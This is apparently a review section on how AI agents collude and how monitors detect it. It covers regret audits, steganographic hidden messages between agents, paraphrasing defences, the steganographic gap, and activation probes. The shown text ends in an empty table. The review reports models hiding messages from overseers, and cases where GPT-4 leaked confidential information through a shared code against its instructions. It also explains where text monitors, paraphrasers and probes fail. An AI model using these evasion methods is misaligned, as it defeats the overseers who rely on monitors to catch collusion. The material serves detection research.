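A regret audit asks how much more a seller could have earned by choosing differently while its rivals' prices stayed the same. Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed auditing sellers' records in this way in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). They use calibrated regret, which considers each price the seller charged and asks whether another price would have been better in those same periods:

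$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_p\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\big[u_t(p')-u_t(p)\big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $p_t$ is the price charged in period $t$, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned then. In the two-seller example, when both sellers always charge the monopoly price, each has a regret of 0.07 per period, because a price of 1.66 would have earned it 0.41 instead of 0.34. At competitive prices, each seller's regret is zero.

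The record must show how sales respond to prices the seller didn't usually charge. The proposal therefore lets sellers add occasional price experiments to their algorithms, though these slightly increase regret and the time needed. To allow for uncertainty, a seller with suitable records should pass if its true regret is below a threshold, and should probably fail only if its estimated regret is at least twice that threshold.

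A simpler form of regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole record. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found this measure too weak, because an opponent can manipulate some algorithms with low regret of this form into charging high prices. The paper's improved audit uses the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data.

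It still has a loophole, because a seller can pass by pretending its costs are higher than they are. In the two-seller example, 1.92 would be the competitive price if both sellers had a unit cost of about 1.53 instead of 1. Auditors who can't check costs independently could mistake monopoly pricing for competition.

High regret doesn't distinguish collusion from poor learning either. A colluding seller passes up a short-term gain because it expects punishment, while an incompetent one doesn't notice the gain. A regulator might reasonably object to both if customers overpay, but an investigator who wants to know whether agents are coordinating still has to test how they respond to a price cut.

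### Regret in cooperative teams

Agents on one team don't compete for customers, but an investigator can still ask which of them gave up rewards. The Colosseum framework of Nakamura and colleagues does this in simulated tasks such as assigning software tickets and moving patients between hospitals. It calculates each agent's regret by finding the best action that agent could have taken while everyone else's actions stayed the same. It then computes

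$$\text{coalition advantage}=\text{average regret of the others}-\text{average regret of the suspects}.$$

Suppose A and B have regrets of 0 and 1, while C and D have regrets of 4 and 3. The advantage of A and B in average regret is $3.5-0.5=3$. A and B may have steered C and D into bad choices, or they may have had easier jobs or chosen first.

This measure can reveal collusion that leaves the team's total score almost unchanged. In the hospital task, the researchers told some agents to favour their own coalition without visibly harming the group. When the coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, the team did about as well as an honest one, but the coalition usually did better than the other agents.

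The evidence for spontaneous collusion is much weaker. Across 19 models, giving two agents a private channel raised their average advantage by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19. Scores from the language model judging their conversations rose reliably, by 0.51 on a scale of 0 to 5. But on one version of that scale, a 2 can mean mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so ordinary teamwork might explain the increase. GPT-4.1 mini gained a significant advantage in a larger follow-up with 50 random seeds, but the researchers had chosen it because it stood out in the first experiment.

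Colosseum can calculate regret from a log without rerunning the agents because each task ends after one round of decisions and has an exact scoring rule. In a long rollout, one different choice can change everything that follows, so the investigator would have to estimate what would have happened or rerun the agents from that point. Colosseum also assumes that the investigator already knows which agents to suspect.

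## Hidden messages in ordinary text and the limits of detecting them

The sellers in the pricing experiments could collude without exchanging messages. Agents that talk to each other as part of their job can also collude by hiding a second message in text that their operator reads, a practice called steganography. Unlike an encrypted message, which an observer can detect but not read, a steganographic message looks like ordinary text, so the observer doesn't notice that it exists.

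### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons described the standard example of hidden messaging in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through a warden who reads every note. An encrypted note would make the warden suspicious, so they need notes that look harmless but mean something else to them. In the version in the talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, the warden lets them write because their notes might reveal more about their crime. They committed it together, so they had a chance to agree on a secret key beforehand.

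With AI agents, the operator or a monitoring program plays the warden. It can't forbid messages, because the agents need them to do their work. The agents may never have met, but copies of one model share their training, which can help them coordinate much as an earlier meeting would.

### What a monitor can learn from the text

In 1998, Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Let $P_C$ be the probability distribution of ordinary text and $P_S$ that of text with a hidden message. The relative entropy, or divergence, between them is

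$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

Divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A smaller divergence makes the senders' hidden messages harder to detect, and at zero divergence the hiding is perfectly secure.

Suppose agent A normally calls half of its changes a "small tidy-up" and the other half a "minor cleanup". When it is hiding messages, it writes "small tidy-up" 60% of the time. The divergence is

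$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx0.02\text{ nats}.$$

As with Ghanem's detector, recall can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the square root of half the divergence. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the limit for one message is therefore

$$0.01+\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.11.$$

No monitor that reads only the text can catch more than about 11% of such messages. In this example, the most a monitor can catch is even lower, at 1.2%, which it achieves by flagging one in fifty "tidy-up" messages at random.

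If A sends 100 independent messages, the divergences add up to 2 nats, and the formula gives a limit of 101%. A limit above 100% doesn't restrict detection, and a monitor can begin to detect the coordination just by counting words. An alarm set at 62 or more uses of "tidy-up" in 100 messages would go off in about 1% of innocent transcripts and 38% of coordinated ones. With 500 messages and a threshold of 277, the false-alarm rate is still about 1%, but recall rises to 98%.

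A longer transcript doesn't make perfectly hidden messages easier to detect, because each message adds no evidence. Suppose agent A still uses each of two phrases half the time, but now chooses between them using a secret it shares with agent B, so the order looks random to anyone else. However many phrases the monitor counts, its recall will never exceed its false-alarm rate.

A can also make itself harder to detect by hiding less information. If it writes "tidy-up" 51% of the time instead of 60%, the divergence over all 100 messages is only about 0.02 nats. B will then learn very little, but that may be enough. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a channel with almost no capacity can still let agents select a damaging outcome. A single bit could tell B whether to approve a dangerous change, so limiting how much information leaks does not limit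 the harm.

These calculations also assume that the monitor knows how often A normally uses each phrase. In a long transcript, a small error in this baseline looks like strong evidence of a hidden message. If the true rate for this kind of work is 55% instead of 50%, the threshold of 277 will flag about 45% of innocent 500-message transcripts.

### Proofs that some messages are undetectable

Theorists have shown that senders can make hidden messages undetectable under several sets of assumptions.

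In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn replaced Cachin's standard with a more practical one, which lets text with a hidden message differ from ordinary text as long as no monitor with realistic computing power can tell them apart. Messages can be hidden this well if the two parties share a secret key, the sender can draw samples of ordinary text, and the usual assumptions of cryptography hold.

In 2023, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed how to achieve zero divergence, so that even unlimited computing power would not help a monitor detect hidden messages. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates their two main theorems, which identify all the perfectly secure procedures and which of them carry the most information. The result requires that the parties have already exchanged a private key over a secure channel, that the distribution of ordinary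 text is known, and that the monitor reads the text without altering it. According to *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023), experiments with the language model GPT-2 and the audio model WaveRNN went well.

Both results rely on a shared key, which agents from different companies might not have. *Undetectable conversations between AI agents via pseudorandom noise-resilient key exchange* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2026) addresses this with a key exchange, in which two parties create a shared secret through messages an eavesdropper can read. The exchange can be secure only against a monitor with limited computing power, and the agents need enough freedom in what they write in ordinary messages.

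None of these theorems implies that a given model will hide messages, or even that it could without help. They also apply only to a monitor that just reads text. An operator can also rewrite messages before delivering them, watch what the receiver does afterwards, or examine the agents' internal states.

### What models have done

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic tests of language models' ability to collude secretly, and found limited ability in six models up to GPT-4. Without communicating, two copies of GPT-4 settled on the same simple coding scheme about 56% of the time and on the same complex one about 16% of the time. In a group test, GPT-4 agents coordinated undetected by the overseer about 26% of the time. Without tools, GPT-4 could not carry out the encryption that more advanced methods need. The researchers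 thought that monitoring and standard security would probably be enough for the models of that time, but noted that GPT-4 was much better than its predecessors.

They also gave GPT-4 confidential information about a company and told it not to share this with a user who wanted investment advice. It withheld the information until it and the user had some knowledge in common that could serve as a code and that it believed the overseer lacked. Then it passed the information on.

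Motwani and colleagues explain why training might encourage hidden collusion. If collusion helps agents reach their goal and is penalised only when the monitor notices it, colluding undetected earns the highest score, so agents can learn to do it without intending to deceive. According to Rose and colleagues, Mathew and colleagues (2024) observed that badly specified training rewards led models to develop simple hidden communication without being prompted to, and that paraphrasing did not reliably stop it.

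In much of the 2025 research, the sender and receiver are the same model, which hides its reasoning from a monitor. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies. Zolkowski and colleagues found that models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse on longer or more complex tasks. Skaf and colleagues trained a small Qwen model while penalising certain expressions in its reasoning. The model learned to use substitutes, including in cases it had not seen in training. Schoen and colleagues found strange wording in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. This wording may be a code or a harmless side effect of training.

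By 2026, some of the earlier limits no longer held. Rose and colleagues report that Rippin and colleagues showed language models can carry out secure steganography if they have a coding environment and something to coordinate on. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes five open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, that were deliberately trained to hide 32-bit secrets in their text. Training stopped once a model transmitted more than half of the new secrets without error. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 0.8% to 6.4%, so an operator who tested only general ability might not notice.

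The most worrying result did not require such training. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), several pairs of frontier agents learned through repeated interaction to pass on a confidential finding, even though their instructions forbade it and a monitor read every message.

There is much less evidence from real deployments. The agents on OpenAI's message board in July 2026 wrote mostly in plain English, and they didn't need to hide their messages because nobody was reading them.

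### Comparing suspicious text with ordinary text

The oldest detection method is to look for differences from ordinary text, such as unusual word frequencies. Anwar and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for a model's written reasoning, because nobody has a sample known to be free of hidden messages. To collect one, an investigator would already have to know which texts contain them. Samples from another model are a poor substitute because models reason in different styles.

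The problem is less severe for messages between agents, because isolated copies of the same model can supply a baseline, as they can for new conventions. This baseline doesn't help detect a code that the model learned in training, since all its copies share that code.

Another approach is to ask a language model whether the text looks suspicious. The model would flag the strange wording in o3's reasoning even if that wording is harmless, and it can miss a well-hidden message because the message looks normal. In a blackjack task by Rose and colleagues, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs even after seeing examples.

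Motwani and colleagues warn that standard methods for detecting hidden messages may raise so many false alarms that they disrupt the agents' work. These methods are still useful for screening because they need few resources, and Anwar and colleagues suggest using them to choose texts for tests that need more.

### Paraphrasing and checking for lost performance

An operator can have another model paraphrase every message before delivery. If a code depends on the choice between "tidy-up" and "cleanup", paraphrasing should destroy it. This defence can also serve as a test. If the receiver does much worse with paraphrased messages, the original wording may have carried something useful.

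Anthropic uses a more elaborate test, which Roger proposed in 2025, to check whether a model has learned to encode its reasoning during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward):

1. Collect reasoning that led the trained model to correct answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Take two copies of the model from before reinforcement learning. Train one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
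4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

One test for encoded reasoning compares a copy of a model trained on the original text with a copy trained on paraphrases of it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the original wording may have contained a code. Anthropic ran this test on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no other leading lab had publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning.

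The test relies on paraphrasing to remove any code, so Anwar and colleagues checked whether it does. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject applications from the summaries alone. In this artificial task, nationality fully determined the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The model was right every time with each of the six codes they tried. The researchers then had a paraphraser rewrite 1,000 summaries per code, using either a mild prompt adapted from Roger's or an aggressive one that told it to disrupt every possible code.

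| What carried the code | Accuracy after mild paraphrasing | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two synonyms | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral or sceptical report | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive one disrupted the four that depended on format or wording, but barely affected the two that depended on meaning. Its result for the synonyms, 38%, is worse than guessing. The paraphraser may often have replaced one synonym with the other, reversing the code instead of removing it.

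Aggressive paraphrasing also changed or lost relevant information in 16% of summaries, according to a language-model judge, compared with 3% for the mild version. In one case, it turned annual expenses into monthly expenses. When the researchers paraphrased summaries that contained no hidden code, the accuracy of a model that judged them on the finances fell from 67% to 59% at rejecting applications.

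Either outcome of the test is therefore ambiguous. If performance drops, the paraphraser may have removed a code or useful facts. If it doesn't, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived. The new copies may also fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples. However, the researchers planted their codes, and codes that arise naturally may be messier and easier to disrupt, so the experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail but not how often.

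For messages between agents, an investigator can reduce the ambiguity by also paraphrasing the messages of groups known to be innocent. If the suspects lose much more performance than the innocent groups do, the loss is less likely to come from damage to the content.

Paraphrasing can't reliably remove codes that depend on meaning. Motwani and colleagues proved that even ideal paraphrasing leaves agents a hidden channel, whose capacity can be as large as their freedom to choose what to say. If agent A has found four bugs, its choice of which to report first can carry up to two bits, and a faithful paraphrase has to keep that choice. The operator could shuffle the order, but if A had put the most urgent bug first, shuffling would hide which one that was.

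### Comparing an insider with an outsider

Even a perfectly hidden message is of no use to the agents unless the receiver acts on it. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure how much a text helps the suspected receiver, the insider, and compare this with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, the outsider. Let $U$ be the best average score that a model can reach on some task chosen by the investigator. The steganographic gap is

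$$\Delta=\big[U_{\text{in}}(\text{with text})-U_{\text{in}}(\text{without})\big]-\big[U_{\text{out}}(\text{with text})-U_{\text{out}}(\text{without})\big].$$

Suppose the task is to identify faulty code changes. A's notes raise B's accuracy from 50% to 90%, but the outsider's only from 50% to 60%. The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Dividing this by B's gain of 40 points gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of B's benefit from the notes is unavailable to the outsider. Comparing an agent's decisions with those of a fresh copy can reveal a learned phrase, but it shows only that the two read a text differently. This method extends that comparison by showing that one agent gets more use out of the text.

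The researchers tested this with small models that tracked a series of coin flips and used codewords for heads and tails. One model, the insider, had learned four codewords. The normalised gap was 0.92 with an outsider that knew no codewords, and 0.29 with one that knew two of the four. It was about zero when the insider and outsider were the same model. That supports the calculation but is little evidence about false alarms, since two identical models will always get the same benefit from a text.

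In the loan task, the insider was more accurate than the outsider by 27 to 52 percentage points for all six codes, including the two that survived aggressive paraphrasing. But part of the largest gap was spurious, because the researchers had trained the outsider on short summaries with bullet points and it did badly on longer ones. When they asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, reducing the gap from 52 points to about 35.

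An innocent text in an unfamiliar style could cause a false alarm in the same way, and so could a less capable outsider. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outsiders of different ability, because a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a code. Their experiments measure average gaps, not recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, so an investigator would still have to run the test on many innocent texts to set a threshold.

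A code can also be missed if the outsider is too weak. In one experiment, a small model started from a lower score than the insider and gained more from readable text, which made the gap negative. An outsider closely related to the insider can make a code harder to detect for a different reason, possibly because it can partly decode the text. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, outsiders based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5.

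If every model can read the code, there is no gap. In a version of the loan task based on earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to signal the decision by the tone of its summaries, without mentioning nationality. An untrained model could predict the decision from the summary just as well, with about 88% accuracy, so by the researchers' definition this isn't steganography. An operator who had forbidden decisions based on nationality would still want to know about it, but a test for private codes would miss it. Farquhar and colleagues found that their model also began with a public code but moved to a private one after much more training.

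The investigator also has to pick the right task. Anwar and colleagues encoded the words in mathematical reasoning but left the digits readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to predict the answer, because the outsider could rely on the numbers, but it was large when the task was to find remarks about being tested. They suggest running a set of tasks based on specific threats, though the results then need the usual correction for multiple tests.

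The test works only if the investigator can replay the text to both models and safely observe what they do. It will miss an insider that acts on the message much later or deliberately does badly during the test. But it is well suited to the short but dangerous messages that worry Schroeder de Witt, because a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines whether B makes the right choice.

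### Combining evidence from repeated runs

A test too weak to settle one case may be enough if the same agents work together many times. According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), *Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) applies several text-based tests to repeated runs of fixed groups of agents and combines the results into a sequential test, which updates the evidence as new data arrive.

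Sequential tests let an investigator check the evidence after every message while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary p-value, an investigator who recalculates after every message and stops as soon as the result looks significant will eventually get an alarm by chance. One simple sequential test multiplies likelihood ratios. In the example where A writes "tidy-up" 60% of the time instead of 50%, the product starts at 1. Each "tidy-up" multiplies it by $0.6/0.5=1.2$, and each "cleanup" multiplies it by $0.4/0.5=0.8$. If A is innocent, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the investigator keeps watching. If A is using the code, the product reaches 100 after about 230 messages on average.

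The same rule combines evidence from separate runs. If three independent runs each give a ratio of 5, the product is 125 and the alarm goes off, although no single run would have been convincing.

Multiplying the ratios from several tests is valid only if each test adds new evidence. Suppose a test of word frequencies and a test of repeated phrases both respond to the same harmless habit, and each gives a ratio of 10. Multiplying them gives 100, but this counts one observation twice. If the agents change partners between runs, the evidence about any one pair may never build up.

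Mohsin and Rahman add that *Audit the Whisper* did not include agents that were told to collude and refused. It therefore can't show how often the method would wrongly flag such agents as colluding.

Against perfect hiding, more runs help only if the combined test also includes what the receiver did after reading.

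## Using model activations to detect colluding groups

A perfectly hidden message leaves no trace in the text, but the agents that write it and act on it still have to process it. If colluding changes their activations (the numbers inside the network) in a consistent way, a monitor with access to them might detect a colluding group whose messages all look innocent.

### From activations to an alarm

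Most detectors of this kind work in five steps:

1. Record each agent's activations as it finishes a message, usually at the middle layers of the network.
2. Train an activation probe, a small classifier, on examples from colluding and innocent agents.
3. Use the probe to give every agent a score.
4. Combine the agents' scores into one number for the group.
5. Raise an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold chosen on innocent rollouts.

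The probe is usually a logistic regression, which finds the direction in the space of activations that best separates colluding from innocent agents. Let $\mathbf w$ be that direction, scaled to length one, and $\mathbf z_i$ agent $i$'s activations after standardising each number. The agent's score is

$$s_i=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf z_i.$$

Mohsin and Rahman compute this at three middle layers of the model Qwen3-14B, average the results, and rescale them so that innocent messages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3 is three standard deviations above the mean for innocent messages.

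Suppose five agents score 3.1, 2.7, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, and the monitor doesn't know how many of them are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman use a subset scan, a method with roots in the search for unusual regions on a map. For each possible group of $k$ agents out of $n$, it compares the average score inside the group, $m_{\text{in}}$, with the average outside, $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n-k)}{n}}\;\big(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}}\big).$$

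The square root adjusts for group size, because an average over fewer agents is noisier. The group with the highest $S$ is the suspected coalition. For any given size, the group with the highest $S$ consists of the agents with the highest scores, so the monitor has to check only one group per size, which here means 4 groups instead of all 30.

| Suspected group | Average inside | Average outside | $S$ |
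|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3.10 | 0.73 | 2.12 |
| 3.1, 2.7 | 2.90 | 0.07 | 3.10 |
| 3.1, 2.7, 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.19 |
| 3.1, 2.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.53 | −0.10 | 1.45 |

The scan identifies the first two agents. If innocent scores are independent and normally distributed, a group chosen in advance would reach 3.10 about 0.1% of the time. Because the scan picks the best of 30 groups, an innocent team would reach that value more often, but at most about 3% of the time. Real scores rarely meet these assumptions, so the threshold should come from innocent rollouts instead of this calculation.

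### Why no test is best for every group

A likelihood-ratio test would be the best possible test if the exact distributions of scores with and without collusion were known. But each possible colluding group implies a different distribution, and a test that works well for one group can work poorly for another.

In a simple example, ten agents have scores that are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, when none of them is colluding. One test uses the highest score and another uses the average of all ten, and each has a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate.

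| What collusion does to the scores | Recall using the highest score | Recall using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Raises two agents by 3 | 72% | 33% |
| Raises eight agents by 1 | 14% | 58% |

The same trade-off applies over time. A group's worst round is the best evidence of rare but strong collusion, while the average over all rounds is better for detecting collusion that is constant but weak. Rose and colleagues therefore recommend trying several tests on the kind of task the agents will do.

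There are two general ways to compromise, and neither is best in every case. A generalised likelihood ratio test uses the likelihood ratio for whichever group looks most suspicious. The subset scan amounts to this test when scores are normal with a known variance. A mixture test averages the likelihood ratio over all possible groups.

### Alarms during a long rollout

An operator would rather stop a colluding group halfway through a rollout than learn about it at the end. A running likelihood ratio, like the one that can reveal a code in repeated messages, makes this possible. Its general form is

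$$\Lambda_t=\prod_{r=1}^{t}\frac{p_1(x_r\mid x_1,\dots,x_{r-1})}{p_0(x_r\mid x_1,\dots,x_{r-1})}.$$

Here $x_r$ is what the monitor observes in round $r$, $p_1$ is the probability of that observation under collusion, and $p_0$ is its probability if everyone is innocent. If the alarm threshold is $1/\alpha$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on collusion in every round, at odds that are fair if the agents are innocent. The ratio $\Lambda_t$ is the gambler's money after round $t$. In a fair game, the expected amount stays at one dollar under any rule for when to stop. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 dollars. If the gambler reached 100 dollars more than 1% of the time, the average outcome would exceed one dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. Jean Ville proved the general result in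 1939.

When the colluding group is unknown, the monitor can keep a separate ratio for every possible group and average the ratios with weights fixed beforehand. The guarantee still holds because an average of fair bets is also fair. Taking the highest ratio at each moment would break the guarantee, because that amounts to choosing a bet after seeing the result.

Most detectors produce scores, not likelihood ratios. Rose and colleagues suggest turning each round's result into a p-value $p$ and then into a factor by which to multiply the gambler's money:

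$$F(p)=\frac{1-p+p\ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}.$$

A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of about 4.5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.64. Four rounds in a row at 0.01 would push the total past 100. Because the total can be checked at any time, this test is slower than one whose length is fixed in advance.

The guarantee also requires each p-value to be valid given everything that happened before. An innocent agent with an unusual assignment might score high in every message. If the p-values don't account for this, the monitor will treat the same harmless fact as new evidence each time. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method at scale.

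Mohsin and Rahman tested a live alarm that used a simpler rule. They set the threshold so that only 1% of innocent discussions would cross it, and the alarm caught 93% of collusion attempts before the discussion ended. But innocent agents scored higher than expected when their prompts had unfamiliar wording, so thresholds set in the usual way could cause too many false alarms. When they instead set the threshold using discussions with another unfamiliar wording, the measured false-alarm rate was 1.0%, with 86% recall.

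### HELIOS and NARCBench

Rose and colleagues call their framework HELIOS, short for Hidden-state Ensemble Lens for Identification Of Scheming. They test it on NARCBench, a benchmark in three parts:

- *Core* has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as deciding which of two patients should get a liver. Four agents discuss the case and vote. In the collusive version, two of them have a secret motive and agree on a plan in a private channel first.
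- *Transfer* has 72 runs of six other kinds of work, including code review, stock analysis and news writing.
- *Stego* has 20 blackjack games, each played once with collusion and once without. One colluder counts cards and passes on the count through table talk, and the other bets accordingly. Each pair invents a new code.

The researchers trained probes only on the committees and applied them unchanged to the other two parts. They combined the agents' results in five ways: the highest score, the gap between the top two agents and the rest, a classifier on several summaries of the scores, a classifier on all four agents' activations, and the average similarity between agents' activations. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five methods.

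| Model | Other kinds of work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best method on each model scored 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack, but the researchers could tell which method was best only after running all five. On GPT-OSS, the similarity between activations scored 0.99, while the gap between agents scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. On DeepSeek, similarity scored lowest.

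The blackjack sample is also small, so a detector that raises no false alarms in 20 innocent games could still have a real false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. On the other kinds of work, the best method on Llama caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Rose and colleagues gave those tasks to eight Qwen agents, two of which were colluding, AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.64.

Claude Sonnet missed nearly half of the collusive blackjack games when it had seen examples only from the committees. After seeing examples of card counting, with codes that were not in the test, it classified all 40 games correctly. The text evidently contained enough evidence for a monitor that knew what to look for. This weakens the claim, based on the blackjack result, that probes can find what readers of the text cannot.

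The probes detected collusion almost perfectly, even in games where the colluders' code conveyed little information. In successful card counting, the second colluder's bets rise with the count, but the correlation averaged only 0.42, and in one game it was −0.88. Rose and colleagues kept those games because the colluders were still trying. The detection results suggest that the probes were responding to what the agents were trying to do, or to their instructions, and not to the hidden message.

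### Collusion that nobody instructed

Every colluder in NARCBench was told to collude. To test whether the probes also work when agents have no such instruction, Rose and colleagues used an environment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A fault in the environment stops the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, and some agents approve the work anyway.

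The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds in which at least one agent colluded. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing.

A language model found explicit statements of coordination in only 2 of these 229 rounds, but the count may be low because many of the rounds were careless approvals with no plan behind them. An agent that approves work it couldn't check may be colluding or may just have poor judgement, and Rose and colleagues say that more analysis is needed to tell which.

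Mohsin and Rahman got a very different result. On episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, their probe performed at chance, but a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues had generated new episodes with a Qwen model and searched only the agents' justifications and reflections. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Neither study's probes reliably detected collusion that arose by itself.

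Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate the message board of July 2026 with GPT-OSS 120B. In 1,152 runs of four agents, only four agents posted a solution for others to use. The probes scored between 0.55 and 0.74, but these scores are almost no evidence of how well the probes work, because four positive cases are far too few. The researchers had also trained the probes on a different model and cut its longer lists of activations to fit, although there is no reason to expect positions in the two models' lists to correspond.

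### Measuring distance from normal behaviour

A detector can also do without examples of collusion. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe AcMAS, which learns only what normal activations look like. It works as follows:

1. Run the agents on innocent tasks and save each one's final-layer activations $h$ at the end of every response.
2. Scale each list to length one and average them to get a prototype, $\mu$.
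3. For each new response, compute the distance from the prototype:
$$\delta=1-\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\cdot\mu.$$
4. Flag the agent if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments.

The tests of AcMAS used agents that an attacker had compromised through misleading prompts, tool results or memories. AcMAS had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.92 to 0.95 in five tests, whether agents worked in rounds or at their own pace. The best competing method in each test analysed the network of messages between agents, and scored 0.69 to 0.74 when agents worked in rounds and 0.42 to 0.46 when they didn't. The prototype needs about 50 benign runs, and checking a response takes a few milliseconds.

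AcMAS checks every response, so with a false-alarm rate of 4% to 7%, it would wrongly flag about four to seven of every 100 innocent responses. It also judges each agent separately, so an investigator who wants to know which agents are working together has to combine its results using another method.

Unscripted conventions pose a further problem for AcMAS. When agents work in rounds, it keeps updating the prototype from the agents it has not flagged, so the prototype will move with a group whose behaviour changes slowly enough. Xu and colleagues leave attacks that shift activations gradually as an open problem.

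### The instruction or the decision

The colluders in NARCBench and the compromised agents in the AcMAS tests had text in their context that the innocent agents lacked. A detector could score almost perfectly by responding to that text, whatever the agents decided. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman showed that detectors mostly do this.

They reused the 50 committee scenarios with three to eight agents, any number of which might collude. The instruction to collude arrived in the first, second or third of four rounds of discussion. They also added agents that resembled colluders. Some received the same instruction and refused it. Some used a private channel for an honest purpose, and others openly declared a preference for the option that colluders were pushing.

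The study identifies three pitfalls in how researchers had tested such detectors. The simplest is *outcome leakage*, which occurs when a monitor examines a committee after it has voted, so the data include the result. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detects nothing before it. The AUROC of two language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored everything before the vote and included the 588 of 1,000 attempts that failed.

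The second pitfall is that a detector may respond to the instruction to collude rather than to collusion itself. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from agents that had refused (AUROC 0.46). Xu and colleagues have not released their code, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS from its description. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of the honest agents with a private channel, and 19% of ordinary agents.

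A new probe, trained on data that also included refusers and other innocent agents, caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' prompt contained an extra sentence stating that they had decided not to take part, and the probe could have relied on it. When the researchers removed the instruction, that sentence and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages, AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

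A weakness of this test is that a probe may fail on edited contexts simply because it has never seen any like them. Mohsin and Rahman repeated the test with a code-review task and two larger models, and AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Only the code-review result met their preset standard for a successful replication. The instruction therefore seems to account for most of the signal, though less of it in the repeats than in the main test.

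Agents that ignored the instruction provide independent evidence. The probe still flagged 59% of the cases in which they made no private deal and did not vote for the colluders' option, compared with 90% of the cases in which colluders acted on the instruction.

The third pitfall is overrating probes because they look impressive next to monitors that read the conversation. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman gave a classifier the option every agent had supported in every round. It caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, so they argue that the text contains little evidence of collusion.

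But in the same tests, a classifier based on word counts caught 20% and a language-model judge caught 25%, so 5% is not a true upper limit. Tone or phrasing must have provided some evidence beyond the positions that agents took. The argument still holds for comparisons with the probe, which caught 86% largely because it had access to the effects of an instruction that no reader of the conversation could see.

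### Detecting the decision itself

To find out whether activations also reflect an agent's decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to collude. They then trained a probe to separate the agents that colluded from those that refused. Since both groups had received the same prompt, the probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart. The table compares this probe's AUROC with that of the probe trained on agents told to collude.

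| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
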